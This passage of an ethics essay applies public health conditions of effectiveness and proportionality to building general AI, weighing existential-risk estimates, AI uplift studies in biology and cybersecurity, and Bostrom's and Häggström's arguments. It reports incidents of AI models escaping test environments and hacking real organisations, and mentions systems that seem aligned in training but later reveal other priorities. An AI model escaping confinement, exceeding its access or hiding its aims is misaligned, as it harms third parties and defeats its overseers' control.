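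A developer might look for authority elsewhere, as others without public office have done. The theologian Dietrich Bonhoeffer, whom the Nazis executed over the 1944 plot to kill Hitler, accepted that people low in the political hierarchy or outside it could act, but only after those above them had failed. A company could argue that governments have failed to protect humanity from pandemics and nuclear weapons. But Bonhoeffer also required clear evidence of serious misrule, reasonable assurance of success and the exhaustion of other means, so a company that relied on his argument would still have to meet conditions similar to those of Childress and colleagues.

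A developer could stop claiming to act for the public good and say instead that it is just running a business. It would still be exposing people to a risk of death without their consent, but it would have given up the one argument that might have justified doing so.

### Public health ethics and AI so far

Using public health ethics to govern AI is a fairly recent idea. Wagner, Doerr and Schmit, in *AI Governance* (2024), recommend it as a toolset for decisions that involve both individual and collective interests. In their view, American policy on AI and data still relies on notice and individual consent, which medical ethics developed for doctors and researchers dealing with particular people. These safeguards fit poorly when a system affects whole populations. They cite a review of 638 voluntary frameworks for AI in which none of the 78 themes concerned public health, and they knew of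 no deliberate use of "a public health lens" in developing AI governance. They mention existential threats but set them aside to focus on harms such as widening health inequality.

Others have since taken up parts of the approach, mostly for AI in health care. In *What is Ethical Accountability?*, Goldstein (2026) uses the 2002 paper's moral considerations and its account of public accountability to comment on a proposal for governing AI in public health. In *Ambient Intelligence as a Public Good in Healthcare*, Luenprakansit and Schulman apply Nancy Kass's related framework to cameras and sensors that monitor hospital wards. They keep ordinary medical ethics for a patient's own care and use public health ethics for shared spaces, where people cannot easily opt out. In *Predicting pandemics, predicting people*, Adam, Osmaan and colleagues (2026) at Somali National University make necessity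 and proportionality the first two principles for AI systems that track disease. This is some evidence that these tests are useful outside the United States.

In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) adapt epidemic surveillance to reports of AI accidents and misuse, but they do not draw on public health ethics. For self-driving cars, the phases they inferred from a public incident database alone agreed with California's mandatory reports at close to chance level, although experts reading the same data did better. Health officials can often support a claim about effectiveness with good population data. These results suggest that an AI developer will find that much harder.

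These works deal with particular uses of AI or with the harm it has already done. Neither Childress and colleagues nor these later writers have applied the five conditions to the decision to build general AI at all, so doing so extends the framework.

### The consequentialist objection

Consequentialists, who judge acts only by their outcomes, may accept effectiveness and proportionality and reject the other three conditions. They will say that if building general AI makes extinction less likely overall, the absence of consent or a mandate matters only through its effects. They may add that letting everyone die in a pandemic that AI could have stopped would hardly respect their autonomy.

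AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026), a polemical guest commentary, claims that a large fraction of the people involved in AI development lean towards utilitarianism, the best-known form of consequentialism. Its evidence is mostly personal and professional ties to the effective altruism movement, plus one researcher's estimates, so it does not establish how common the view is. But if even some of the people who make decisions about AI development are utilitarians, an argument that assumes all five conditions will not persuade them.

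Consequentialists would have to accept more than the first two conditions, effectiveness and proportionality. Anyone who wants the best outcome must compare building general AI with every other option, not just with doing nothing. Suppose that humanity faces a 20% risk of existential catastrophe, that building general AI now would reduce the total risk to 15%, and that building it ten years later with better safety methods would reduce it to 10%. Building now is effective and does more good than harm, but a consequentialist should reject it. Comparing the alternatives in this way is much of what the necessity condition requires. Consequentialists may also have reason to accept the public justification condition, because a company that has to explain itself to outsiders is more likely to hear about its mistakes.

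Childress and colleagues disagree with strict consequentialists on a narrow point. If two ways of building general AI were equally safe and beneficial, and only one had the agreement of the people at risk, Childress and colleagues would require that one. A strict consequentialist would have no reason to prefer it, and would give up the agreement if getting it made the outcome even slightly worse.

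## Effectiveness: would general AI probably lower the other risks?

Childress and colleagues use the word "probably" in their effectiveness condition, but their example of a measure that fails it has "little chance" of success. "Probably" suggests a chance above one half, while "little chance" suggests something more like one in ten. A measure with a one-in-three chance of success falls between the two.

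The rule should settle such cases, because the example only illustrates it, and a measure with a one-in-three chance of success fails the rule. Allen and Selgelid come close to this reading. In their restatement, a measure that infringes liberty to a high degree and is "expected to be unlikely to succeed", as this one would be, is most likely impermissible. But they are discussing heavy infringements, which leaves room for a measure that is unlikely to succeed but burdens people little. Kass (2001), in *An Ethics Framework for Public Health*, proposed a similar rule of thumb, that a programme with greater burdens needs stronger evidence. Few burdens are heavier than exposing everyone to a risk of extinction without asking them, so a developer of general AI cannot expect much leniency.

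A developer might reply, using Bostrom's surgery analogy, that a one-in-three chance of rescue is worth taking if humanity's situation is desperate enough. That may be true, but weighing the chance of success against the stakes belongs under the proportionality condition. The reply also assumes that a failed attempt would leave the patient no worse off than the disease would have.

### A chain of assumptions

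Kass suggests listing the assumptions behind a programme and looking for data on each. A campaign against heart disease, for example, assumes that it will reach people at risk, that they will learn its message and change their habits, that they would not have changed them anyway, and that the change will prevent heart attacks. Such campaigns are often good at teaching people and less good at changing what they do. Kass warns that health officials are most likely to skip this check when an assumption seems obvious.

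The claim that general AI would lower a particular hazard rests on at least four assumptions:

1. Developers build the system, and it does what they intend.
2. The system is able to lower the hazard.
3. The people who control it use it for that purpose.
4. Other people do not use it, or a similar system, to raise the same hazard by as much or more.

Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 0.8 chance that the system works as intended, a 0.7 chance that such a system could lower the hazard, and a 0.6 chance that people would then use it to do so. The chance that all three hold is 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.6, or about 0.34, even though each is more likely than not. This figure does not allow for misuse by others. For an even chance overall, three equally likely assumptions would each need a probability of about 0.79, and four would each need about 0.84.

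A developer could fairly object that AI might lower a hazard in several ways, so one failure would not matter much. Against pandemics, it might improve vaccines, early detection and protective equipment. If each of these had a 0.42 chance of working (0.7 × 0.6), independently of the others, the chance that at least one worked would be about 0.8. Multiplying by the 0.8 chance that the system does what its makers intend gives 0.64, which is well above one half. The calculation is generous, because a government that neglects vaccines will probably neglect detection too, and because one success might not reduce the hazard by much. But it shows that the claim can hold even if it depends on a long chain of assumptions. Adding more routes cannot raise the total above 0.8, because they all depend on the system working as intended.

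AI may also increase a hazard instead of reducing it. Suppose that a hazard has a 10% chance of causing an existential catastrophe this century, and that AI has a 34% chance of halving that risk. If AI otherwise has no effect, the expected risk falls to about 8.3%. If AI otherwise raises the risk to 13%, because attackers gain more from it than defenders do, the expected risk is about 10.3%, slightly higher than without AI. With these numbers, AI raises the expected risk if failing to halve it means adding more than about 2.6 percentage points. These figures exclude the one-off AI risk, which belongs under proportionality.

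### Do the systems do what their makers intend?

Events in 2026 bear on the assumption that AI systems will work as intended. In July OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a confined test environment, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a site where AI developers store and share code. Days later Anthropic reviewed its own records, and its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations during tests.

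The incidents differed in seriousness. Michigan Public's *Why did OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models hack other companies?* (2026) attributes Anthropic's to human error and reports that the attacks went undetected at first. In September the European Union began looking into another incident, in which OpenAI agents took over a German site. "We have seen many losses of control recently," the EU spokesman Thomas Regnier said, quoted in The Star's *EU probing OpenAI agents' takeover of German site* (2026). By early December the EU was assessing the two companies' replies to its questions and could open formal investigations that month, according to Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026).

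None of these incidents came close to a catastrophe, and Anthropic's models were taking part in tests of hacking skill, so their attempts to hack something are not surprising. Human error is also a less alarming explanation than a model with hostile aims. Still, a developer that promises protection is promising that the whole arrangement will work, including its own staff and test environments. The delay in noticing may be the most worrying part, because people can't correct a fault until they notice it.

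Both companies disclosed the incidents, and Anthropic urged other laboratories to do similar reviews. It is much better to find such faults while systems are still fairly limited than to find them later. But the incidents make it harder to assume a figure like 0.8 for systems much more capable than today's.

### Engineered pandemics

AI could help against engineered pandemics by speeding up the design of vaccines and drugs, spotting unfamiliar pathogens in hospital or sewage data, and checking orders for synthetic DNA. Much of the same knowledge could also help someone make a pathogen. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, worry that AI might let one motivated person do what previously took a team of experts and considerable resources.

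The best test of this worry so far was fairly reassuring. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran a randomised trial with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked without guidance on tasks that model the production of a virus from its genetic sequence. One group could use only the internet, while the other could also use leading AI models without the usual safety filters. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it.

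AI did seem to help with parts of the work. People who had it got further through almost every step the researchers tracked, and in a pooled analysis they were about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so the true effect could have been nothing or a substantial gain. During the trial, people without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them, while those with it became less convinced that it had.

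Novices gained far more on biology tasks done on a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. The novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four tests that had an expert comparison. The AI models often scored higher alone than the novices did using them, so the novices were not getting all they could from the models.

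Laboratory work takes practical skill as well as knowledge, which probably explains much of the difference between the two results. This should not reassure us for long, because the models in the laboratory trial are now well over a year old and both teams studied novices. A trained biologist, who knows what to ask and can recognise a wrong answer, might benefit more from AI, and sooner.

Physical limits slow defenders too. In January 2020 Moderna settled the design of its Covid-19 vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence, but American regulators did not authorise the vaccine until December. Trials and manufacturing took up most of the time in between. An AI system that designed vaccines instantly would have saved only days, although one that also shortened the trials or found a better way to make doses could have saved many lives.

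General AI might therefore lower the risk from engineered pandemics, especially if governments had already built the factories and monitoring systems needed to act on its designs. The two studies measure how much AI helps people do potentially dangerous biology. A developer who wants to show that AI will probably protect people needs comparable evidence on how much it helps people detect and stop outbreaks, and must then compare the two effects.

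### What cybersecurity shows about attack and defence

A cyberattack is unlikely to end humanity by itself, though an attack on power grids or military systems could make another catastrophe more likely. Cybersecurity is a useful example mainly because AI is already changing both attack and defence, and people have begun to measure the results.

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusually strong hacking skills, and gave it to selected organisations through Project Glasswing so that they could secure their software. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reviewed the public evidence on these skills in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). The review distinguishes between finding a flaw in software and exploiting it, both of which an attacker needs to do. Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks, which mostly measure exploitation,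 and Mythos Preview scored about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months.

The evidence on finding flaws is more favourable to defenders, but also less clear. Serious flaws recorded at 21 notable organisations were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, said that leading AI models had done the equivalent of a year's testing in under three weeks. But Project Glasswing offered up to $100 million in credits for using Mythos Preview, so more searching may account for much of the increase. Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw in curl, a heavily audited piece of software that its maintainers had already checked with other AI tools.

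After a software flaw is found, someone has to write a patch and every user has to install it, while an attacker needs only one unpatched machine. Epoch AI therefore expects that if models like Mythos became widely available, defenders would have to patch flaws much faster to prevent a big rise in successful attacks.

Other assessments differ on how much cyber risk Mythos poses. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports significant improvement in multi-step simulated attacks. But the journalist Tom Quinn pointed out that the institute could not determine whether the model could meaningfully attack well-defended systems. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, by the policy institute IAPS, calls for urgent action on what it regards as a national security risk. However, Reuters' *EU has had productive meetings with Anthropic*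 (2026) reports that by June, early fears that Mythos would enable attacks seemed overstated.

So far, defenders have probably gained at least as much from Mythos as attackers have, in good part because Anthropic gave defenders the model first. Such a head start does not last. If the earlier trend continued, other leading models would have reached the level of Mythos Preview by about November 2026. The defenders' advantage may survive if they used the head start to repair their most important software. A count of flaws found cannot settle whether it will, and a fall in successful attacks would be much better evidence.

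The case partly supports the risk-reduction claim by showing that a developer can direct a dangerous ability towards protection, at least for a while. It supports less strongly the assumption that other people will not use similar systems to raise the same hazard, because that depends on every developer with a comparable model and on anyone who steals or copies one.

### Nuclear war

Better analysis might help governments verify arms treaties, recognise false alarms and understand an opponent's intentions. In 1983 a Soviet officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that a satellite warning of American missiles was false. A more reliable warning system would have avoided the risk of his judging wrongly.

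But if the Soviet Union had handed the decision to an automatic system that relied on the satellites, the outcome could have been far worse. Grey and Segerie's list of AI dangers includes autonomous weapons that remove human oversight from lethal decisions. AI might also help one country find another's hidden submarines and missiles, or break into its command systems. Either could tempt a frightened government to strike early. The race for general AI is also dangerous, because a country that expected a rival to gain a decisive advantage might prefer to fight before that happened.

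Direct evidence on the net effect is scarce. The cyber tests provide a little evidence. AI's attack skills are improving, but the tests do not establish whether they would work against well-defended systems, and military command networks are presumably among the best defended. The main doubt about AI's protective benefits is whether people would use it to reduce the danger of nuclear war. Governments have known for decades how to reduce that danger, for instance by keeping fewer missiles ready to launch, and have often chosen not to. It is not clear why leaders would be more willing to take good advice from a machine than from people. It is therefore hard to say that general AI would probably reduce the risk of nuclear war, and it could well increase it.

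### Climate change and natural catastrophes

AI's role in climate change is more straightforward. It can help engineers find better battery materials, run electricity grids and perhaps develop new sources of clean energy. It also uses a lot of power. The International Energy Agency's *Energy and AI* (2025) estimated that data centres used about 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024 and projected that their consumption would more than double by 2030. The agency also estimated that wide adoption of existing AI applications could cut emissions in 2035 by the equivalent of about 5% of energy-related emissions. The potential saving is useful but modest, and it depends on countries adopting the applications.

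General AI could do much more than existing AI applications, and may well be more likely than not to help prevent severe warming. Such warming could kill very large numbers of people, but enough would probably survive to rebuild, so preventing it would lower existential risk only a little.

General AI is most likely to meet the effectiveness condition for asteroids and supervolcanoes. Nobody is trying to make a volcano erupt, so no attacker would benefit from the same technology. Asteroids are a partial exception, since a method for pushing one away from the Earth could in principle push one towards it. A capable and well-aligned system might improve deflection, devise ways to grow food under a darkened sky, or help people settle beyond the Earth.

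The risk from these hazards is also already small. *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 300,000 years. If natural events had carried even a 1 in 10,000 chance of extinction each year, the chance of surviving that long would have been about one in ten trillion. The true annual risk is therefore almost certainly much lower, and a developer who eliminated it entirely would lower total existential risk only slightly over any period that concerns people now living.

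### Can anyone show the effect in advance?

Developers may object that this standard is impossible to meet, because general AI does not yet exist and nobody can run a trial of it. Nobody could have proved the benefits of electricity or antibiotics before developing them, and a society that demanded such proof would have gone without both.

The condition is less strict than the complaint suggests, because it requires only a probable effect. Proponents can also gather evidence in stages, as drug developers do when they move from laboratory tests to small trials and then to larger ones, stopping if the results are bad. HIV testing in pregnancy became much easier to justify once a trial had shown that zidovudine worked. Kass is stricter than Childress and colleagues about what should happen before such results arrive. She wants "sound data rather than informed speculation", and holds that a programme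 should not go ahead if no data support its assumptions.

A developer could test many of the assumptions behind the risk-reduction claim with systems much less capable than general AI. It could measure whether hospitals that use AI detect outbreaks earlier, or whether companies that use it suffer fewer successful attacks. Randomised trials like the one by Hong and colleagues could cover defensive work as well as dangerous work. Good results would replace some of the guesses with estimates, though they would not prove that general AI would lower the other risks.

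A staged trial needs a result that would make the researchers stop, chosen before they see the data. Developers might answer that they already work in stages, since they release one model, watch what happens, and then release a better one. This is partly true, and Project Glasswing in particular resembled an early trial with selected participants. But without a stopping rule, people may learn a good deal from each release without using it to decide whether to continue.

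Results from one stage may also fail to carry over to the next. A vaccine stays the same between the small trial and the large one, but each AI model differs from the last, and the hope is that general AI will differ a great deal. Grey and Segerie describe systems that appear aligned during training but reveal other priorities once they are capable enough. If that can happen, good behaviour in weaker systems is limited evidence about stronger ones, and it is least informative about the assumption that all the others depend on. The last stage also has no control group, because the arrival of general AI would affect everyone.

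Critics of AI face much the same uncertainty, since they cannot show in advance that general AI would raise the other risks. But Childress and colleagues write that it is "essential to show" the protective effect, which puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to infringe. Missing evidence therefore counts against the developer, although better evidence could remove the objection.

### Existential risk as a whole

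Whether general AI would lower the other risks overall depends on which hazards make up most of the total. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord judged engineered pandemics to be about thirty times as likely as either nuclear war or climate change to cause an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years. He rated natural catastrophes as less likely still. These are one person's informed guesses, but if the ordering is roughly right, general AI is most likely to help with hazards that contribute little to the total. Engineered pandemics contribute the most, and AI could either reduce or increase that risk.

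A developer can reasonably say that a well-aligned general AI would be powerful enough to lower the other risks, for example by making vaccines in days or by making software nearly impossible to break into. That is possible, so the claim clearly has more than a "little chance" of being true. But the argument relies on abilities no one has yet observed, in a system its makers would have to control better than they controlled their test models in 2026. General AI would probably lower some of the smaller risks, but developers have not shown that it would probably lower existential risk as a whole. Given what they are asking everyone else to bear, they have not yet met the effectiveness condition.

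## Proportionality: do the benefits outweigh the risk and the wrongs?

Even if general AI would lower the background hazard, it might not lower it by enough. The proportionality condition requires the probable benefits to outweigh both the one-off AI risk and the wrongs involved in imposing it, such as the lack of consent. Risks are easier to compare with each other than with wrongs, so it makes sense to compare the risks first. If the benefits don't outweigh the AI risk alone, counting the wrongs can only weaken the case for building general AI.

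### How large an AI risk could be worth taking

Let h₀ be the background hazard without general AI, h₁ the hazard with it, and T the number of years under consideration. If nobody builds general AI, humanity survives those years with probability exp(−h₀T), where exp is the exponential function. If a developer builds general AI now, humanity must first survive its arrival and then live with the new hazard. The chance of doing both is (1 − r) × exp(−h₁T), where r is the one-off AI risk. Building now therefore lowers the total risk only if

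r < 1 − exp(−(h₀ − h₁)T).

Suppose general AI would cut the annual hazard from 0.1% to 0.01%. Building it would then lower total risk over a century only if the AI risk were below about 8.6%. Over 1,000 years, the threshold is 59%. The table gives the thresholds for this case and for hazards ten times larger and smaller.

| Yearly hazard without and with general AI | Threshold over 30 years | Over 100 years | Over 1,000 years |
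|---|---|---|---|
| 1% and 0.1% | 24% | 59% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% and 0.01% | 2.7% | 8.6% | 59% |
| 0.01% and 0.001% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 8.6% |

The time horizon matters so much because humanity would take the AI risk once but benefit from the protection every year. If the background hazard would otherwise stay constant, someone can justify almost any AI risk by looking far enough ahead.

Over 1,000 years, the formula assumes that people in the year 2900 will be no better protected than people today, which is a big assumption. Smallpox killed people for thousands of years, but health workers eradicated it less than two centuries after the first vaccine. Suppose humanity would find other ways to cut the hazard to 0.01% after 100 years. General AI would then add protection only during the first century, and the threshold over 1,000 years would fall from 59% back to 8.6%. T is therefore best understood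 as how long humanity would stay in danger without general AI, regardless of how far ahead one cares about. The hazard could also rise, as Bostrom expects, which would raise the thresholds.

The formula also assumes that general AI would reduce the hazard. If general AI that caused no catastrophe had only a one-in-three chance of cutting the hazard from 0.1% to 0.01%, and otherwise left it unchanged, the threshold over a century would fall from 8.6% to about 3%. If general AI would raise the hazard, no AI risk would be worth taking on these grounds.

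### What people estimate the risks to be

Toby Ord's estimates in *The Precipice* are useful for this comparison because they cover AI and the other dangers together, but they predate ChatGPT. McAleese (2022) used them in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* to ask whether superintelligence should come sooner or later.

| Danger | Ord's estimate of existential catastrophe within a century |
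|---|---|
| AI | 1 in 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Unforeseen human-made dangers | 1 in 30 |
| Other human-made dangers | 1 in 50 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Natural pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |
| Asteroids, volcanoes and other natural events | 1 in 10,000 |

Ord's estimates for the dangers other than AI add up to a little under 9% over the century, or about 0.09% a year, if the dangers are independent of each other. A general AI that removed all of them would be worth a one-off risk of up to about 9%. Ord's figure for AI is slightly higher, and it includes the possibility that nobody builds such a system this century, so the risk if somebody does build one must be higher still. More than half of the 9% comes from dangers that Ord either did not foresee or did not name individually, and it is hard to show that AI would protect anyone from those.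 Without them, the acceptable one-off risk falls below 4%.

McAleese separates two kinds of danger that the formula treats as one. State risks, such as asteroids and nuclear war, build up for as long as humanity remains exposed to them. Step risks come with a particular event, such as the arrival of a new technology. On Ord's figures, state risks total only about 0.003% a year. Eliminating them would justify an AI risk of about 0.3% over a century and 3% over 1,000 years. Nearly all of the remaining risk, about 8%, comes from new technologies other than AI.

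The protective case for general AI therefore depends mostly on step risks. But a step risk does not recur every year, so nobody can extend Ord's 0.09% a year over the next millennium. This removes much of the support for the highest thresholds. McAleese does not rule out building sooner, since superintelligence might help humanity through the other steps, but guesses that another year of safety research would lower the AI risk by about one percentage point. That reduction is about 300 times the state risk that a year's delay would add.

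Newer estimates of the AI risk vary widely. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a 2023 survey in which 1,321 AI researchers estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Their median answer was 5%, but the mean was 16.2% because a minority gave very large numbers. People who attended an event on AI risk at Harvard gave a mean of 50.5% on a slightly reworded version of the question, though this group was self-selected.

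The survey question's wording also matters. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) cites a version in which researchers were asked to assume that AI would outperform people at every task. Of those who answered, 38% gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction. This result is more useful to a developer because the risk-reduction claim also assumes that somebody builds the system.

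Some people who work on AI safety gave much higher figures in the autumn of 2026. Irving, who previously worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance that everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50% in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026). *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) lists two more estimates. Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, gave more than 10% within a decade, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly gave 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. These people chose to speak out, so their numbers are weak evidence of what their colleagues think. But all three know the systems well, and Hubinger and Williams work for companies that build them.

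Forecasters have given lower estimates. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, cite a 2022 forecasting tournament whose participants put the chance of extinction from AI this century at roughly 3%. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how 241 language models from 33 developers answered the 2023 survey question. The 10% figure is close to the middle of the human estimates, but it adds little independent evidence because language models learn from what people write.

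Saeri and colleagues also ran a study in late 2025, in which 272 experts rated 24 kinds of AI risk over several rounds and saw each other's reasons between rounds. The experts estimated a 21.5% chance that AI with dangerous capabilities would cause a catastrophe by 2030 if companies and governments took no further precautions, and a 12% chance if they took practical ones. A catastrophe here could mean a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, so these estimates cannot go into the formula. But they still belong among the harms weighed in judging proportionality, because a disaster that kills a million people is a harm even if humanity survives it.

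Comparing the 2023 survey's 5% median for AI risk with Ord's 9% for all other risks combines one group's relatively low estimate with another person's relatively high one. A developer could use this comparison to claim that general AI meets the proportionality condition, but Ord himself thought AI more dangerous than all the other risks combined. Even using the 5% and 9% figures, if general AI has only a one-in-three chance of removing the other risks, it would reduce them by an expected 3 percentage points, which is less than the 5 points it adds.

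Someone who puts the AI risk at 1% and is confident that general AI would prevent most engineered pandemics can still make a consistent case, on risk alone, for building it. They would have to explain why so many of the people closest to the technology are wrong about the risk.

### Longer lives instead of fewer catastrophes

Bostrom reaches far higher thresholds in his 2026 paper because he counts a different benefit, longer lives for people now alive. He supposes that they have 40 years left on average, and that superintelligence would bring medicine that keeps everyone's mortality at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. About 0.07% of such people die each year, which gives a life expectancy of roughly 1,400 years. If launching superintelligence has a probability x of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy as long as (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which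 is true for any x below about 97%.

His general formula is

x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁) / (q₁ × m₀),

where m₀ and m₁ are yearly mortality before and after superintelligence, and q₀ and q₁ are the quality of life before and after. With 40 years left, m₀ is 1/40, or 2.5% a year.

If superintelligence only removed a background hazard of 0.1% a year, and did nothing about ageing, disease or quality of life, annual mortality would fall from 2.5% to 2.4%. People would gain about 20 months of life expectancy, and the threshold would be 1 − 2.4/2.5, or 4%. Nearly all of the 97% therefore comes from the hope of ending ageing. Bostrom also considers a more modest gain than ending ageing, in which remaining life expectancy rises from 40 years to 60. The threshold is then 33% if quality of life doesn't improve.

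Proportionality covers all of a policy's benefits, so life extension still counts. A developer who relies on it has switched from claiming to reduce risk to promising cures, and needs evidence that general AI would deliver them to everyone. The cures do not have to be very likely for the expected years gained to outweigh the expected years lost. If a superintelligence that did not kill everyone had a 10% chance of giving people 1,400 years, and otherwise left them with 40, the threshold would still be 77%.

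This robustness comes from treating the thousandth year of life as equal in value to the next one. Bostrom points out that few people would accept a coin toss between doubling their remaining years and dying immediately. He allows for this with a utility curve from health economics, but the curve assumes mild risk aversion and would lower the 97% only to about 93%. Discounting future years has a much larger effect. His models often use a rate of 3% a year, and applying it to the simple choice between launching now and never launching reduces the threshold from 97% to 44%, which is still a very high risk to accept.

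A developer also cannot combine Bostrom's 97% with the high thresholds that come from a long horizon, because the 59% threshold over 1,000 years depends on caring about people who will live centuries from now, while the 97% depends on leaving them out. In an earlier paper, Bostrom gave 10¹⁶ as a conservative estimate of how many people could still live on Earth, which is more than a million for each person alive today. If each would live 70 years, and extinction would prevent all of those lives, longer lives for the present population would justify an AI risk of only about 1 in 64,000. Anyone who counts future people fully should therefore return to the earlier question of whether general AI lowers the total risk of extinction.

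### Häggström's criticism and Bostrom's replies

Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, finds Bostrom's argument alarming, partly because Bostrom did so much to persuade people that future generations matter. He objects that Bostrom counts only people who already exist, and mostly counts how long and how well they live rather than what they want, though many want humanity to continue after them. Häggström thinks the average person would find it absurd to accept even a 1% risk of an AI apocalypse in 2030 for the chance to live to 1,000. He also complains that Bostrom's paper never mentions consent, and says that developers should have the agreement of at least a solid majority of the world's population.

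Bostrom answers some of this in his paper. He states openly that he takes a person-affecting view, and he cautions that the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. He also argues that people's concerns for others roughly cancel out, since a grandparent may favour delay for a grandchild's sake while the grandchild may favour speed for the grandparent's. Häggström sees the explicit restriction to existing people as a way for Bostrom to distance himself from the paper's conclusions if critics call them reckless.

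In later discussion of the paper, Bostrom said he would not argue that the person-affecting view is correct, only that it may be part of a more plausible view. He added that governments come closer to serving their present citizens than to serving everyone who might ever live. On consent, he compared his analysis to advice for a patient, who would presumably still make the final decision.

His reply about consent is good because working out the odds of an operation does not force anyone to have it. But by the same reasoning, the paper does not give a developer permission to build general AI. His reply about grandparents is weaker because some people who want humanity to continue are not thinking of a living relative, and nothing in the model offsets that wish. Häggström offers no survey to support his guess about the average person. He is probably right that few people would accept a 95%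 risk, but some who are old or seriously ill might accept quite a large one.

Bostrom says in a footnote that the probability of doom could more generally stand for the expected fraction of humanity that dies. By the same arithmetic, it would be worth killing 96% of people for certain so that the other 4% could live for 1,400 years, because average life expectancy would rise from 40 years to 56. Hardly anyone would approve of that, even if a fair lottery chose the survivors. So a correct sum of life-years can still leave out something that matters a great deal.

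### Weighing the wrongs

Childress and colleagues do not say how many lives saved would outweigh a given wrong. But they require proponents to count the infringements as well as the risk, so a benefit that only just exceeds the risk is not enough.

Suppose that humanity faces a 9% risk of extinction this century, and that general AI would remove it but carry a one-off extinction risk of 8.5%. Building it would lower the total risk by half a percentage point, which would save 40 million lives in expectation in a population of eight billion. But the developer's own system would cause 680 million expected deaths among people who never agreed to the risk. The developer would mostly be replacing an existing danger with one it created. If general AI would instead cut the risk from 50% to 10%, the lack of consent would still be a wrong, but it would be much easier to outweigh.

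Health authorities similarly want a vaccine for healthy children to be far safer than the disease, not just slightly safer, partly because those children might never have caught it. A wide margin also protects against error. Estimates of AI risk vary so widely that a calculated gain of half a percentage point is indistinguishable from a loss.

Fairness can count for or against building general AI. Saeri and colleagues consulted experts, who rated AI users and the general public as most vulnerable to AI risks and suppliers of computing power as among the least vulnerable. The experts assigned most of the responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments. Saeri and colleagues call this a moral hazard because the companies best able to reduce the danger do not bear most of the harm. Extinction is an exception because it would also kill the people who run those companies.

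Bostrom argues that fairness favours building general AI. People who are old, sick or poor have less to lose and more to gain, so a policy that gives priority to the worst off should accept more risk. This is a serious argument, particularly for someone who will die within a few years without a new treatment. But it assumes that new treatments would reach the poor, and Bostrom explicitly leaves aside how the gains would be divided between countries. Young people in poor countries could easily face the same danger as everyone else but get only some of the new treatments, and get them late.

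Trust probably matters least of the three. If people learned that companies had risked their lives based on private estimates, they might refuse useful AI products or ignore official advice in the next pandemic. Those would be real losses, but institutions can rebuild trust over time, and avoiding extinction would matter far more. Damage to trust adds to the case against building only when the expected benefit is already small or doubtful.

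### Proposals for a tolerable risk

Some people have tried to avoid this weighing by naming an acceptable level of risk. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed in 2023 that everyone should have a "Faust parameter", the highest probability of extinction they would accept from continued AI development. His own was 2%. Häggström explains that Aaronson defended this number with a version of the risk-reduction claim, arguing that so much else threatens humanity that the hope of rescue by AI is worth a 2% risk.

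By the threshold formula, a 2% risk is worth taking if general AI would reduce the background hazard by at least 0.02 percentage points a year for a century. On Ord's figures, preventing most engineered pandemics would be enough. Aaronson's number is therefore reasonable if one shares Ord's view of the other dangers and is confident that AI would help. But nearly all the estimates of AI risk given above are higher than 2%.

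Häggström does not specify an acceptable level of risk, except to say that it is far below the present risk, which he judges to be in double-digit percentages. He notes that even a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, a great many for a single product. But he is wary of relying on that calculation, since multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous losses can lead to strange conclusions. He is firmer that developers should have to show that the risk is small before they release a system, which matches the burden of proof in the 2002 framework.

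Regulators in other fields have set limits too. Britain's Health and Safety Executive has long treated a yearly risk of death of 1 in 10,000 as the most that an industry may impose on a member of the public. A one-off AI risk of 5% would equal 500 years of that allowance. Saeri and colleagues say that many risk management frameworks would class a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years as intolerable, and would probably require precautions. A developer could fairly answer that general AI should have a higher limit than an ordinary factory because it would protect people from other dangers, which a factory does not. This is a reason for a higher limit only if the protection is real.

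Anyone who sets a limit must also state what it applies to. If a 2% risk of extinction were acceptable for each new model, extinction would be more likely than not after 35 models, a danger Häggström warns about. The essay *On extinction risk over time and AI* extends this argument to any technology. If it is reasonable to risk extinction once for some benefit, it will be reasonable again, and humanity will eventually go extinct. The essay concludes that people should refuse such risks from now on, unless there is a convincing case that AI would lower the overall risk.

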